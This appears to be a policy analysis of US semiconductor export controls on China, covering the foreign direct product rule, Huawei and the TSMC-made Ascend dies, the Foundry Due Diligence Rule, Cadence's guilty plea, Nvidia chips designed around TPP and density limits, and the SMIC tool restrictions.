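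Part of the decline came from Huawei's sale of its Honor phone business in late 2020, which removed Honor's revenue from Huawei's accounts. Huawei also sold a server business built on Intel-type processors, now called xFusion. CSIS treats both sales as consequences of the controls, because selling the businesses let Huawei save its remaining chips for network equipment and expensive phones. The decline is therefore a fair measure of the harm to Huawei, but it overstates the harm to China's electronics industry, because both businesses continued under new owners.

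The rule also had a diplomatic effect. In July 2020 the British government reversed an earlier decision to allow Huawei equipment in the country's telephone networks and ordered the equipment removed from 5G networks by 2027. Hull pointed out that the government had cited the FDPR as a reason.

The controls did much less damage to Huawei's ability to design chips. CSIS found "no significant erosion" in HiSilicon's work when it examined the 7 nm processor that SMIC made for the Mate 60 Pro, which Huawei launched in August 2023. After the launch, Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones that year, and analysts with contacts among its suppliers reported a target of 60 million for 2024, a quarter of the 2019 figure. Huawei had lacked a factory to make its chips, so using the FDPR to block its access to TSMC held it back only until SMIC's manufacturing was good enough.

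### From one company to a class of chips

The Huawei rule applied to a particular buyer, so it was of little use against China's AI industry as a whole, where any company might buy a powerful chip and pass it on. In October 2022 BIS (2022) kept controlling products of American technology but applied the controls under other conditions. It extended the Entity List version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations, which it marked with a "footnote 4", and added separate versions for advanced chips and for supercomputers.

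| Version of the FDPR | What brings a foreign-made item under control |
|---|---|
| Huawei ("footnote 1"), August 2020 | Huawei or a listed affiliate is a party to the sale, or the item goes into its equipment |
| Listed computing organisations ("footnote 4"), October 2022 | One of the 28 organisations is a party to the sale or is otherwise involved in specified ways |
| Advanced computing, October 2022 | The item is a chip or computer above BIS's performance limits, or one of certain related items, and is going to China |
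| Supercomputers, October 2022 | The item will be used in, or to build or maintain, a supercomputer in China |

The versions overlap but cover different sales. Suppose a Taiwanese foundry uses American tools to make an ordinary server processor, well below the performance limits. The foundry can sell it to a Chinese shopping site without a licence, but needs one if the buyer is Sugon, a supercomputer maker among the 28. It may also need one if it knows that a Chinese buyer will use the processor in a supercomputer. If the chip exceeds the limits, every sale to China needs a licence.

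BIS also controlled the export of chip designs from China. A Chinese company that uses American software to design an AI chip above the limits needs an American licence to send the production design out of China, even to Taiwan. A foundry that works on such a design may itself violate the EAR if the designer had no licence. For AI chips, this denies every Chinese designer the access to foreign foundries that HiSilicon had until 2020. BIS justified the measure by citing the "historical precedent" of chips designed by Chinese companies ending up in military use.

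BIS added the footnote 4 version to the Huawei provision and left Huawei's own restrictions unchanged. Hull also presents the later versions as further uses of the same tool. Among them he lists the application of the FDPR to all of Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022. Months later, BIS applied the FDPR to AI chips for all of China. The two country-wide rules are similar, but Hull does not claim that officials based one on the other.

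BIS has kept widening the versions of the rule that cover chips. In October 2023 it put 13 more Chinese organisations involved in AI chips under footnote 4 and extended the licence requirement for such chips to more countries. In December 2024 it added versions for chipmaking tools.

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the advanced-computing FDPR when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. That scope determines which chips the EAR covers, and a separate list determines which destinations need a licence. An AI chip that TSMC makes for an American designer and ships to a German company in Germany is therefore subject to the EAR, but the shipment needs no licence. The German company would need US permission to resell the chip to a buyer in China.

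### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei again

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI processors and the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The August 2020 rule barred TSMC from making Ascend chips without a licence. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, the die reportedly matched a chip that Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered from TSMC. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo.

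Sophgo was not on the Entity List when it placed its orders, so checking its name against the list would not have flagged it. BIS added it only in January 2025, Verdict reported. Sophgo has denied any connection with Huawei's processor and said it gave TSMC evidence of this. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a wider scheme in which Huawei reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making the dies.

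Unnamed government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated the number of chips matching Sophgo's design at nearly 3 million over several years, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The two estimates count slightly different things.

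Huawei puts two of these dies into each Ascend 910C, the successor to the 910B, so 2 million dies would be enough for at most a million processors. In October 2025, about a year after TSMC stopped the shipments, TechInsights found TSMC dies in several 910C samples, along with components from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Huawei could still use the dies it already held, which makes it harder to judge from Ascend sales how well Chinese factories can make AI chips themselves.

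In April 2025, two people familiar with the American investigation said that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (The Japan Times, 2025). The law already covered the dies, since BIS had required a licence for any such chip with Huawei as its end user. The rule was weak because TSMC relied on its customer to say who would use a chip and how powerful it would be.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

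In October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would combine more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, conceded that this was not enough, because chips with fewer transistors could also exceed BIS's performance limits. A customer could also order a die just below the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful.

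Foundries cannot always tell how a customer's chip will perform. Some contracts forbid them to analyse the design file, and performance can be hard to judge even with the file. BIS decided to rely on the node and the number of transistors instead. A foundry always knows which node it is using, and it can confirm the transistor count with the company that packages the chip.

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025 and shifted the burden of proof to foundries and packaging companies. They must now presume that a logic chip made at the 16 or 14 nm node, or a more advanced one, is an AI chip that exceeds the performance limits and is intended for data centres. Unless they can rebut that presumption, they need a licence wherever such a chip would require one.

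BIS provided three ways to do so. One is for the chip to come from an approved designer. The first list named 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek, and others can apply to the committee that manages the Entity List.

Another way is for the designer to be "authorised", a provisional status for companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries and no parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An authorised designer must give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry checks and reports to BIS every quarter. BIS originally planned to make these companies apply for full approval from 13 April 2026 to keep the status, but BIS (2026) postponed this to 31 December 2026.

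A chip from any other designer could pass if an approved packaging company vouched for its transistor count. BIS initially approved 24 packagers, including TSMC and Samsung. This route mattered most to Chinese designers, which cannot be approved or authorised. BIS excludes them because they may be pressured into giving foundries false information to get restricted chips made.

The rule looks like a direct response to the Sophgo affair. BIS listed Sophgo the same month and wrote that the danger of designers misdescribing their chips was "not hypothetical", citing "persistent efforts" to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. But the broader problem of verifying performance was older, and companies had been asking for clearer guidance since the October 2022 rule.

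It is less clear how strictly officials applied the rule. In August 2026, a member of the House of Representatives called on the government to enforce it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

Three months later, BIS tightened the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which gives designers in places where AI chips need a licence fewer ways to rebut the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the restriction also depends on where the designer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by setting up a design office elsewhere. BIS wanted more oversight of companies from certain countries when they have advanced chips made in third countries. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in South Korea's Electronic Times, reports that BIS sharply reduced the approved-packager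 route to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies abroad. It also describes fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies will lose business.

Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026). The 16 and 14 nm nodes are about a decade old, and Chinese companies use them for chips in phones, televisions and cars. A presumption based on the node is easy to apply, but it covers many chips that nobody would use to train an AI model. While the packager route was open, an honest designer could get such a chip cleared fairly easily. With fewer routes, more of the burden of stopping another company like Sophgo falls on companies that have nothing to do with AI.

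### Objections to the rule's reach

Foreign manufacturers complained early on that they couldn't know enough to comply. One company asked BIS in 2020 how it could "delve that deeply" into the supply and design chains of its customers and suppliers. BIS replied that the August rule made this easier because a foundry no longer had to work out whose design a chip was, and it referred companies to its guidance on knowing their customers. The reply was reasonable for open sales to Huawei, but the Ascend case showed that it helped little when a buyer hid behind another company. BIS has since had to ask much more of foundries.

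An industry association objected that the rule was too broad and asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as simple radio and signal chips made at 28, 65 or 130 nm, which it considered much less important for security. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction with Huawei, as it already did for American-made goods. That reasoning makes sense for a company that officials distrust as a whole, but less so for a country of more than a billion people. In 2022, BIS set a technical threshold for the advanced-computing FDPR. The presumption about 16 and 14 nm chips has now revived a version of the same dispute.

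Another concern is that the rule gives foreign factories a reason to remove American tools, because a factory without them would be free to sell to anyone. Removing them would be hard at present. CSIS wrote in 2023 that no 7 nm factory in the world operated without controlled American technology. But *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* argues that controls work only while the United States and its allies have technology that China needs, and that the restrictions have driven Beijing to develop its own. Hull similarly called export controls in general "a time-limited solution". Both arguments concern how long the rule will work, and neither shows that a weaker rule would have kept Chinese companies buying American technology.

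The rule also raises the question of whether Washington should decide what a Taiwanese company may sell to a Chinese one. BIS defended this reach in 2022 by arguing that conventional controls would not be enough, but it also promised to replace its unilateral controls on advanced chips if a group of supplier countries adopted joint ones. Hull also preferred joint controls, "multi- or plurilateral where we can, unilateral where we must", but he warned that the United States could no longer control a wide range of goods by itself.

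Foreign companies have strong reasons to obey, since they depend on American tools and can face large penalties. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay a $36 million penalty for selling Huawei $72 million of controlled goods and software between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). The November 2026 rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the American export control system.

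## From blacklisted supercomputer centres to performance limits on chips

The foreign direct product rule determines which foreign-made chips American law covers. In 2022, BIS first decided which chips were powerful enough to be controlled regardless of who bought them. For seven years before that, it had tried to keep American processors out of a few Chinese supercomputers by blacklisting the organisations that built and ran them.

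### Intel's chips and the Tianhe-2

At the start of 2015, Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, was the fastest computer in the world. The National University of Defense Technology had built it with American chips. According to Electronics360, it had 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeon processors and three Xeon Phi accelerators. It ran at about 33 petaflops, and Silicon UK reported that the Chinese government planned to raise that to more than 110 that year with newer Xeon chips.

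The Commerce Department stopped the upgrade before it blacklisted the supercomputing centres. In August 2014 it told Intel that it needed a licence to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi parts for certain Inspur supercomputer projects. Intel confirmed to The Register (2015) that it had applied and been refused. In February 2015, BIS put the university and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List, which extended the refusal from Intel to all sellers.

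The 2015 listing was also milder than later ones. In *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a policy of case-by-case review for the four Chinese organisations, although it linked their machines to nuclear weapons work. The same notice set a presumption of denial for seven people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates. BIS said it had given no warning because organisations that knew a listing was coming might stock up, adopt new names or change their addresses.

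China's supercomputers kept getting faster. In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, built in Wuxi entirely with Chinese-designed processors, ranked first in the world at 93 petaflops. The university finished upgrading Tianhe-2 in 2018, replacing the Xeon Phi with accelerators of its own design, and reached 61 petaflops on the same test. The ban therefore delayed one machine by about three years. It probably also gave Chinese designers a more secure customer, but they were already at work before it, since an earlier Sunway supercomputer had used Chinese processors in 2011.

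### From the machines to the designers of their chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next targeted the companies behind the new processors. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) named three organisations that led China's work on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations a second. They were the university; the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to a military research institute; and Sugon, a computer maker that had publicly acknowledged military customers.

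Along with Sugon, BIS listed three companies in which Sugon held stakes directly or indirectly. These were Higon and two chip businesses in Chengdu, one of them known as Hygon. AMD was a partner in the Chengdu businesses and had licensed them the x86 processor design that most servers use. BIS judged that Sugon's ownership created a significant risk of the three companies becoming involved in military work, though it did not accuse them of doing any themselves. All five newly listed organisations faced a presumption of denial.

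The 2019 notice also showed how easily the university had got round its listing. It had kept buying under the name "Hunan Guofang Keji University", largely a romanization of its Chinese name, and had used four unlisted addresses, all in the same district of Changsha as the one BIS had published.

In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added four more supercomputing centres and three chip designers to the Entity List. The designers were Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) says that all seven had obtained American goods for activities that supported China's military, military modernisation or weapons programmes. Like Huawei's first listing, these listings left foreign foundries largely free to make the designers' chips.

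The October 2022 rule cites all three listings, and 16 of the 28 organisations in its footnote 4 group came from them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The rule's separate control on supercomputers starts at 100 petaflops, which the blocked upgrade of Tianhe-2 would have exceeded. BIS did not give the upgrade as the reason for that threshold, so this may be a coincidence.

### Cadence: ten years from the listing to the plea

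On 18 February 2015, the day BIS listed the university, the export control officer at the design-software company Cadence emailed colleagues that sales to the university would now need a licence. Cadence kept selling anyway, to a customer called Central South CAD Center, which the US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* identifies as an alias for the university. Cadence admitted knowing this.

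There is clear evidence of that knowledge. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary installed equipment on the university's campus. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the customer's real name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". A March 2016 sales presentation described the American embargo on the supercomputer centres and the reason for it. Some of these employees hid the customer's true identity from Cadence's compliance staff, and they earned commission on what they sold.

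Cadence made at least 59 such exports before it ended the relationship in September 2020. It then agreed to let the customer transfer its contracts to Phytium, which some Cadence employees regarded as effectively the same organisation. Cadence continued deliveries to Phytium until February 2021 and stopped dealing with it in March, a month before BIS listed it.

Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025, more than ten years after the listing. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) puts the gain from the offence at $45.3 million and sets three years' probation. The criminal and civil penalties total about $213 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the net cost was a little over $140 million, about three times the gain.

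The penalty was serious, but it came too late to stop the university from having the design tools for five and a half years, while it and Phytium were developing Chinese processors. How much the tools contributed is unknown. The case also shows a limit of the Entity List that better drafting would not have removed. BIS added the "Hunan Guofang Keji" alias in 2019, but sales to the other alias continued for another 15 months because the salespeople knew who the customer was and had reasons not to say so.

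### Limits that rose and a limit that stayed put

In the 1990s, long before the chip controls of 2022, the United States controlled exports of whole computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 a civilian buyer in China could buy a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. But processors improved, and ordinary businesses could soon buy machines this fast. Buyers could also connect many cheap machines to do the work of an expensive one. In 1999 Apple advertised that its new desktop computer was fast enough to fall under the controls. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the 1996 figure.

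Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, explained the break with this practice in a public briefing a few days after the October 2022 rule. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) repeated Sullivan's case for no longer settling for "relative" advantages in advanced logic and memory chips. This is an official statement that earlier policy shaped the new limits by giving officials a practice to abandon.

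Kendler also said that the rule covered only "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today". That was true in October 2022 but became less true each year as new products passed the rule's fixed limit.

BIS needed a new performance measure as well as a new policy. In 2006 it had replaced MTOPS with a measure that counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision scientists use to simulate nuclear explosions or the weather. AI models need much less precision, and engineers usually train them at 16 or 8 bits. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits but fewer than 20 trillion at 64 bits, so the 2006 measure badly understates its AI performance.

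### The letters of August 2022

Nvidia and AMD learned of the new limits before the public did. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it immediately needed a licence to send the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. According to Nvidia's account, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*, the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. AMD had to stop sending its MI250 to China. Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, according to Fortune (2022).

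Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. BIS can send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that particular goods will reach a military user, but it rarely does, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). The letters are fast, but they bind only the company that receives them. Computer makers that put Nvidia's chips into servers got no letter. When one asked about this at the October briefing, Kendler said BIS could not comment on whether particular letters existed. The October rule replaced the letters with a requirement for everyone.

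In 2014 the department had likewise told Intel privately that it needed a licence, months before the public listing. No official has said that the earlier case was the model for the later one.

### The test of October 2022

The October rule required a licence for a chip bound for China if it reached both of two limits:

- Computing power: the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, comes to 4,800 or more.
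- Transfer rate: the chip can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions and leaving out most links to memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two examples of chips that would just reach the first limit, one performing 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and the other 300 trillion at 16 bits. Because the speed is multiplied by the bit length, a company can't avoid the limit by advertising its figure for only one precision. If the results differ between precisions, the highest counts. Many AI chips can skip zeros in a calculation, which doubles their advertised speed, but BIS disregarded that gain. Otherwise, it used the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

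The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above one limit, and its NVLink connection runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the other limit. BIS had evidently written the test around this chip, as the terms of Nvidia's letter also suggest.

The transfer rate matters because a large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among hundreds or thousands of chips that must exchange intermediate results at every step of training. If the links are slow, the processors sit idle while they wait for data. Requiring both a high score and a fast transfer rate also excluded products that interested BIS less. A gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a score above 4,800 but no fast link to other cards, so exporters did not need a licence for it in 2022.

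### How the A800 passed

Because the rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid it by lowering just one measure. In November 2022 it announced the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with the NVLink rate cut from 600 to 400 GB/s and its computing power unchanged. The test also counts the ordinary connection to the rest of the server, but the total was still well below 600 GB/s. Nvidia then cut the NVLink rate of the much faster H100 as well. The resulting H800 had more than three times the threshold computing power, and a Chinese company could buy it without a licence.

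The 2022 test limited the speed of links between chips, which buyers could do without more easily than processing speed. Slower links slow training, but engineers can recover part of the loss by reorganizing the work so that chips exchange less data. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, then among the strongest in the world with openly available weights, on 2,048 H800s.

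BIS replaced the test in October 2023. Fortune (2023) described the change as closing a loophole that had let Nvidia and Intel sell less powerful AI chips to China. The new rules were due to take effect on 17 November, but Nvidia disclosed on 24 October that the government had applied them to its products immediately, according to Fortune. By then Nvidia had reportedly taken $5 billion in Chinese orders for 2024 and had hoped to deliver some early.

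### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 test ignores the transfer rate. It keeps the earlier score for computing power, which BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP), and adds a measure of how tightly a designer has packed that power into silicon:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by two because each step consists of two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually count both in their advertised speeds, so TPP is normally the advertised speed times the bit length. The die area includes only silicon made with the three-dimensional transistors that foundries introduced at about the 16 nm node.

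For a data-centre chip bound for China, the rule set these limits:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Get a licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which could then require a licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS, which could then require a licence |

The density limits prevent chipmakers from avoiding the TPP limit by selling smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia had split the A100's design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and a customer could buy three in place of each A100. But each would also have the A100's density of about 6, and so would need a licence. To get below the density limits, a designer has to leave much of the silicon idle or use an older process, and either makes each unit of computing power more expensive.

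The new test covered the A800 and the H800. In a filing, Nvidia also listed the L40, the L40S and the RTX 4090 as covered. BIS treated gaming cards more leniently by letting sellers use the notification procedure, but Nvidia still made a slower RTX 4090 D for China, with a TPP of about 4,700.

The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that Nvidia offered three new data-centre chips, the H20, L20 and L2. By its published specifications, each falls just under a limit. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, against a limit of 2,400, and the L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, against a limit of 1,600. The L20's TPP of about 1,900 is above 1,600, but its density of 3.14 is below the limit of 3.2.

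The next table applies each test to five Nvidia chips, including any that did not yet exist when the test took effect. The scores are based on Nvidia's published figures for the versions with the fastest links and, for the A100 and A800, 80 gigabytes of memory. The last column applies the January 2026 licensing rule, under which BIS will consider sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s.

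| Chip | TPP | Density | NVLink (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test | January 2026 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Licence | Licence | Below |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence | Licence | Below |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence | Licence | Below |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence | No licence | Below |
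| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence | Licence | Below |

The H20 has 85 per cent less computing power than the H100, a far larger cut than Nvidia made to the A800. But BIS had dropped the transfer rate from the test, so Nvidia could give the chip the full 900 GB/s link, and no rule limited the memory on a finished processor. The H20's memory is faster than the original H100's, which suits the chip to running a trained model, as distinct from training one. To produce each word of an answer, the processor must read a large part of the model from memory, and it often spends more time on that than on arithmetic.

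The government took account of this in its April 2025 letter to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, the letter required a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, its link speed or a combination of the two. BIS used these unpublished criteria to stop a chip that had passed its published test.

### Controlling the memory itself

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate product, and sellers had to comply by 31 December 2024. A Chinese company that designs its own processor has to buy this memory, and before then it could order most of it from South Korea without an American licence. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that advanced AI models and supercomputers need HBM's capacity and speed.

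The HBM limit also divides performance by area. A stack needs a licence if it delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package. Every type of HBM then in production exceeded that level, so BIS had in effect used a performance threshold to ban the whole product class.

The control covers memory sold on its own but not memory that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor. In the first months of 2025, a Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM but could not buy the same memory for its own chips. The rule makes sense as a restraint on Chinese chip manufacturing, one of BIS's stated aims, but it did less to limit the computing power that Chinese companies could use.

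### A ceiling for licences

The January 2026 rule uses performance figures to decide which chips qualify for case-by-case review. Its TPP ceiling of 21,000 is more than four times the level at which a licence is required. The Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. Based on AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the ceiling.

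The rule corrects some weaknesses of the earlier tests. It counts memory speed, and it closes an obvious loophole by requiring every connection between the processor and its memory to count toward either the memory figure or the figure for links to other chips. BIS also no longer relies on brochures. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm the chip's TPP, memory speed, link speed and memory capacity. The applicant must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

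BIS also made it hard to design a chip to fit under the performance ceiling. It limited the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and capped the computing power exported to China through each product at half of what American customers had received through it. A chip that Nvidia made only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero.

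BIS has meanwhile begun to add up TPP across whole data centres as well as measuring single chips with it.

### Are fixed limits a good idea?

The main advantage of performance limits is that an exporter can apply them without judging anybody's intentions. When a participant in the 2022 briefing asked what definition of artificial intelligence BIS had used, Kendler answered that the controls depended on a chip's technical properties, not on a definition of AI. Nvidia can work out a chip's TPP before making it, and a customs officer can look it up. The university's aliases and Cadence's coded emails would not have helped get an A100 past a limit that applies to all of China. Smugglers can still lie about what is in a box or where it is going, but they can no longer rely on a legal sale to an unlisted name.

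The drawback of a published limit is that engineers can design chips to stay just within it. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned chipmakers in December 2023 that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". But the H20 stayed free of a licence requirement for another sixteen months, until the next administration imposed one.

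Designing a chip to just meet a limit is not in itself evasion. Whether it defeats the rule depends on what the designer had to give up. Nvidia cut the A800's link speed by a third, but the chip remained nearly as useful for training, so the fault was in what BIS had chosen to measure. The H20 lost most of its computing power, so the 2023 limits did roughly what BIS wanted for training. The chip became a problem mainly because running models had grown more important than BIS had allowed for. A better measure can fix the first kind of failure, but the second will recur as long as the uses of chips keep changing faster than the rules.

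BIS could send companies letters instead of publishing numerical limits, as it did in August 2022 and April 2025. A letter takes effect at once and can name a product. But other companies can't read it, so they don't know whether their own chips are safe to sell, and a manufacturer may spend a year developing a chip that officials then block without notice. The H20 cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in unsaleable stock and purchase commitments in one quarter.

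Adding more measures also makes the rules more complex. The 2022 test used two numbers, but by 2026 an exporter had to consider TPP, performance density, memory density and memory speed, with different limits for different purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in 2024 that finely adjusted controls "tend to be more complex than broader controls", but preferred them because they do less damage to ordinary trade.

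The oldest objection to performance limits is that ordinary products catch up with them. That led officials to raise the limit in the 1990s, and computers below the new one needed no licence. The same thing has already begun to happen with chips, as a video game card passed 4,800 in the same month that BIS introduced the figure. The January 2026 policy instead leaves the limit in place, so officials still examine each sale above it and can change their minds.

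## SMIC and controls on what chipmaking tools are used for

Limits on the AI chips that China can import matter much less if a Chinese foundry can make equivalent chips, and SMIC is the best placed to do so. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 but still let it buy nearly all the machines it needed. In 2022 BIS tried basing controls on what a factory makes, and in 2024 it went back to naming factories, on much harsher terms.

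### The listing of December 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed SMIC and ten related companies on 18 December 2020, citing military-civil fusion and evidence of dealings between SMIC and "entities of concern in the Chinese military industrial complex". Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in a press release that SMIC "perfectly illustrates the risks of China's leverage of U.S. technology".

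The rule was less strict than Ross's words had suggested. Suppliers now needed a licence to sell SMIC anything subject to the EAR, but BIS applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required for production of semiconductors at advanced technology nodes". It defined these nodes as 10 nm and below, and gave extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology as an example of such an item. It would review all other applications case by case. Sixty of the other parties that BIS listed in the same notice faced a presumption of denial for all items subject to the EAR, as Fujian Jinhua had since 2018.

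### Why the wording blocked so little

A chip factory puts each wafer through hundreds of steps in which machines deposit thin films, print patterns, etch, clean and measure. According to CSIS, nearly all the machines that can make chips at 10 nm and below can also make them at 14 nm and above. Chipmakers routinely move machines to newer production lines, which they call "capex recycling". Industry sources told CSIS that chipmakers sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of their equipment between these nodes.

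An etching machine bound for SMIC's 7 nm line was therefore not "uniquely required" for 7 nm, because it could also make 14 nm chips. Suppliers truthfully said so in their applications, and BIS officials frequently approved them, for sales worth nearly $42 billion in about six months. The officials were following the text of the rule, which did not match the purpose their leaders had stated. CSIS heard that BIS typically refused applications for SMIC's most advanced factories from August 2021, although the rule's wording had not changed.

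Many sales did not need a licence. American toolmakers build much of their equipment in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and a machine made there could fall outside the EAR. The same kind of gap had let American chipmakers keep supplying Huawei from foreign factories in 2019. BIS closed that gap for Huawei four months before it listed SMIC, but did not extend the foreign direct product rule to SMIC in the same way until 2024.

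The listing clearly blocked EUV machines, but only ASML makes those, and the Dutch government was already blocking their export. SMIC had been selling 14 nm chips since 2019, so it already owned most of the equipment it needed for 7 nm.

### Printing 7 nm chips without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, while the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nm. In a single exposure, such a DUV machine can print lines no closer than about 80 nm, measured from centre to centre. The finest wiring on a 7 nm chip needs lines about 40 nm apart. (The "7 nm" is a name for the generation and doesn't measure anything on the chip.)

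Multi-patterning gets around this by splitting one dense pattern into several sparse ones. To make lines 40 nm apart, a factory can print every second line, leaving 80 nm between them, then shift the pattern by 40 nm and print the rest. In another version, the factory prints once, deposits a film on both sides of each line and etches away the original line, leaving two lines for every one printed.

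The extra steps take time and tie up more deposition, etching and inspection machines. They also add chances for error, since a misalignment of a few nanometres can ruin a chip. EUV makes production faster and more reliable, but it isn't essential for 7 nm chips, which TSMC was mass-producing by 2018 with DUV machines alone.

SMIC took the same route. According to CSIS, it was selling 7 nm chips by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. The first were for mining cryptocurrency, and such chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense blocks of memory. To make more complex chips, SMIC needed practice in 2021 with the machines it already had, but not necessarily more machines.

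### What the October 2022 rule changed

The October 2022 rule made the licence depend on the factory. A seller needs one for any item subject to the EAR, including a spare part, if it knows the item will help make chips at a Chinese factory that produces any of the following:

- logic chips at the 16 or 14 nm node or below
- DRAM chips at 18 nm or below
- NAND flash, the memory that stores files, with 128 or more layers.

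BIS also restricted sales to chip factories when the seller did not know whether they made advanced chips, and sales that would help Chinese companies build chipmaking equipment. It reviewed license applications for Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial. An American company could no longer defend selling an etching machine to SMIC's 7 nm factory in Shanghai by saying that the machine could also be used to make older chips.

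The rule required "US persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies, to get a licence to support advanced production in China, even if they worked only with foreign goods. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, explained the aim three weeks later at CNAS, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). Estevez wanted to stop Americans from calibrating machines on these production lines or making decisions about them, and added, "I was not trying to go after the billing clerk." American toolmakers ended on-site and remote maintenance at the advanced factories.

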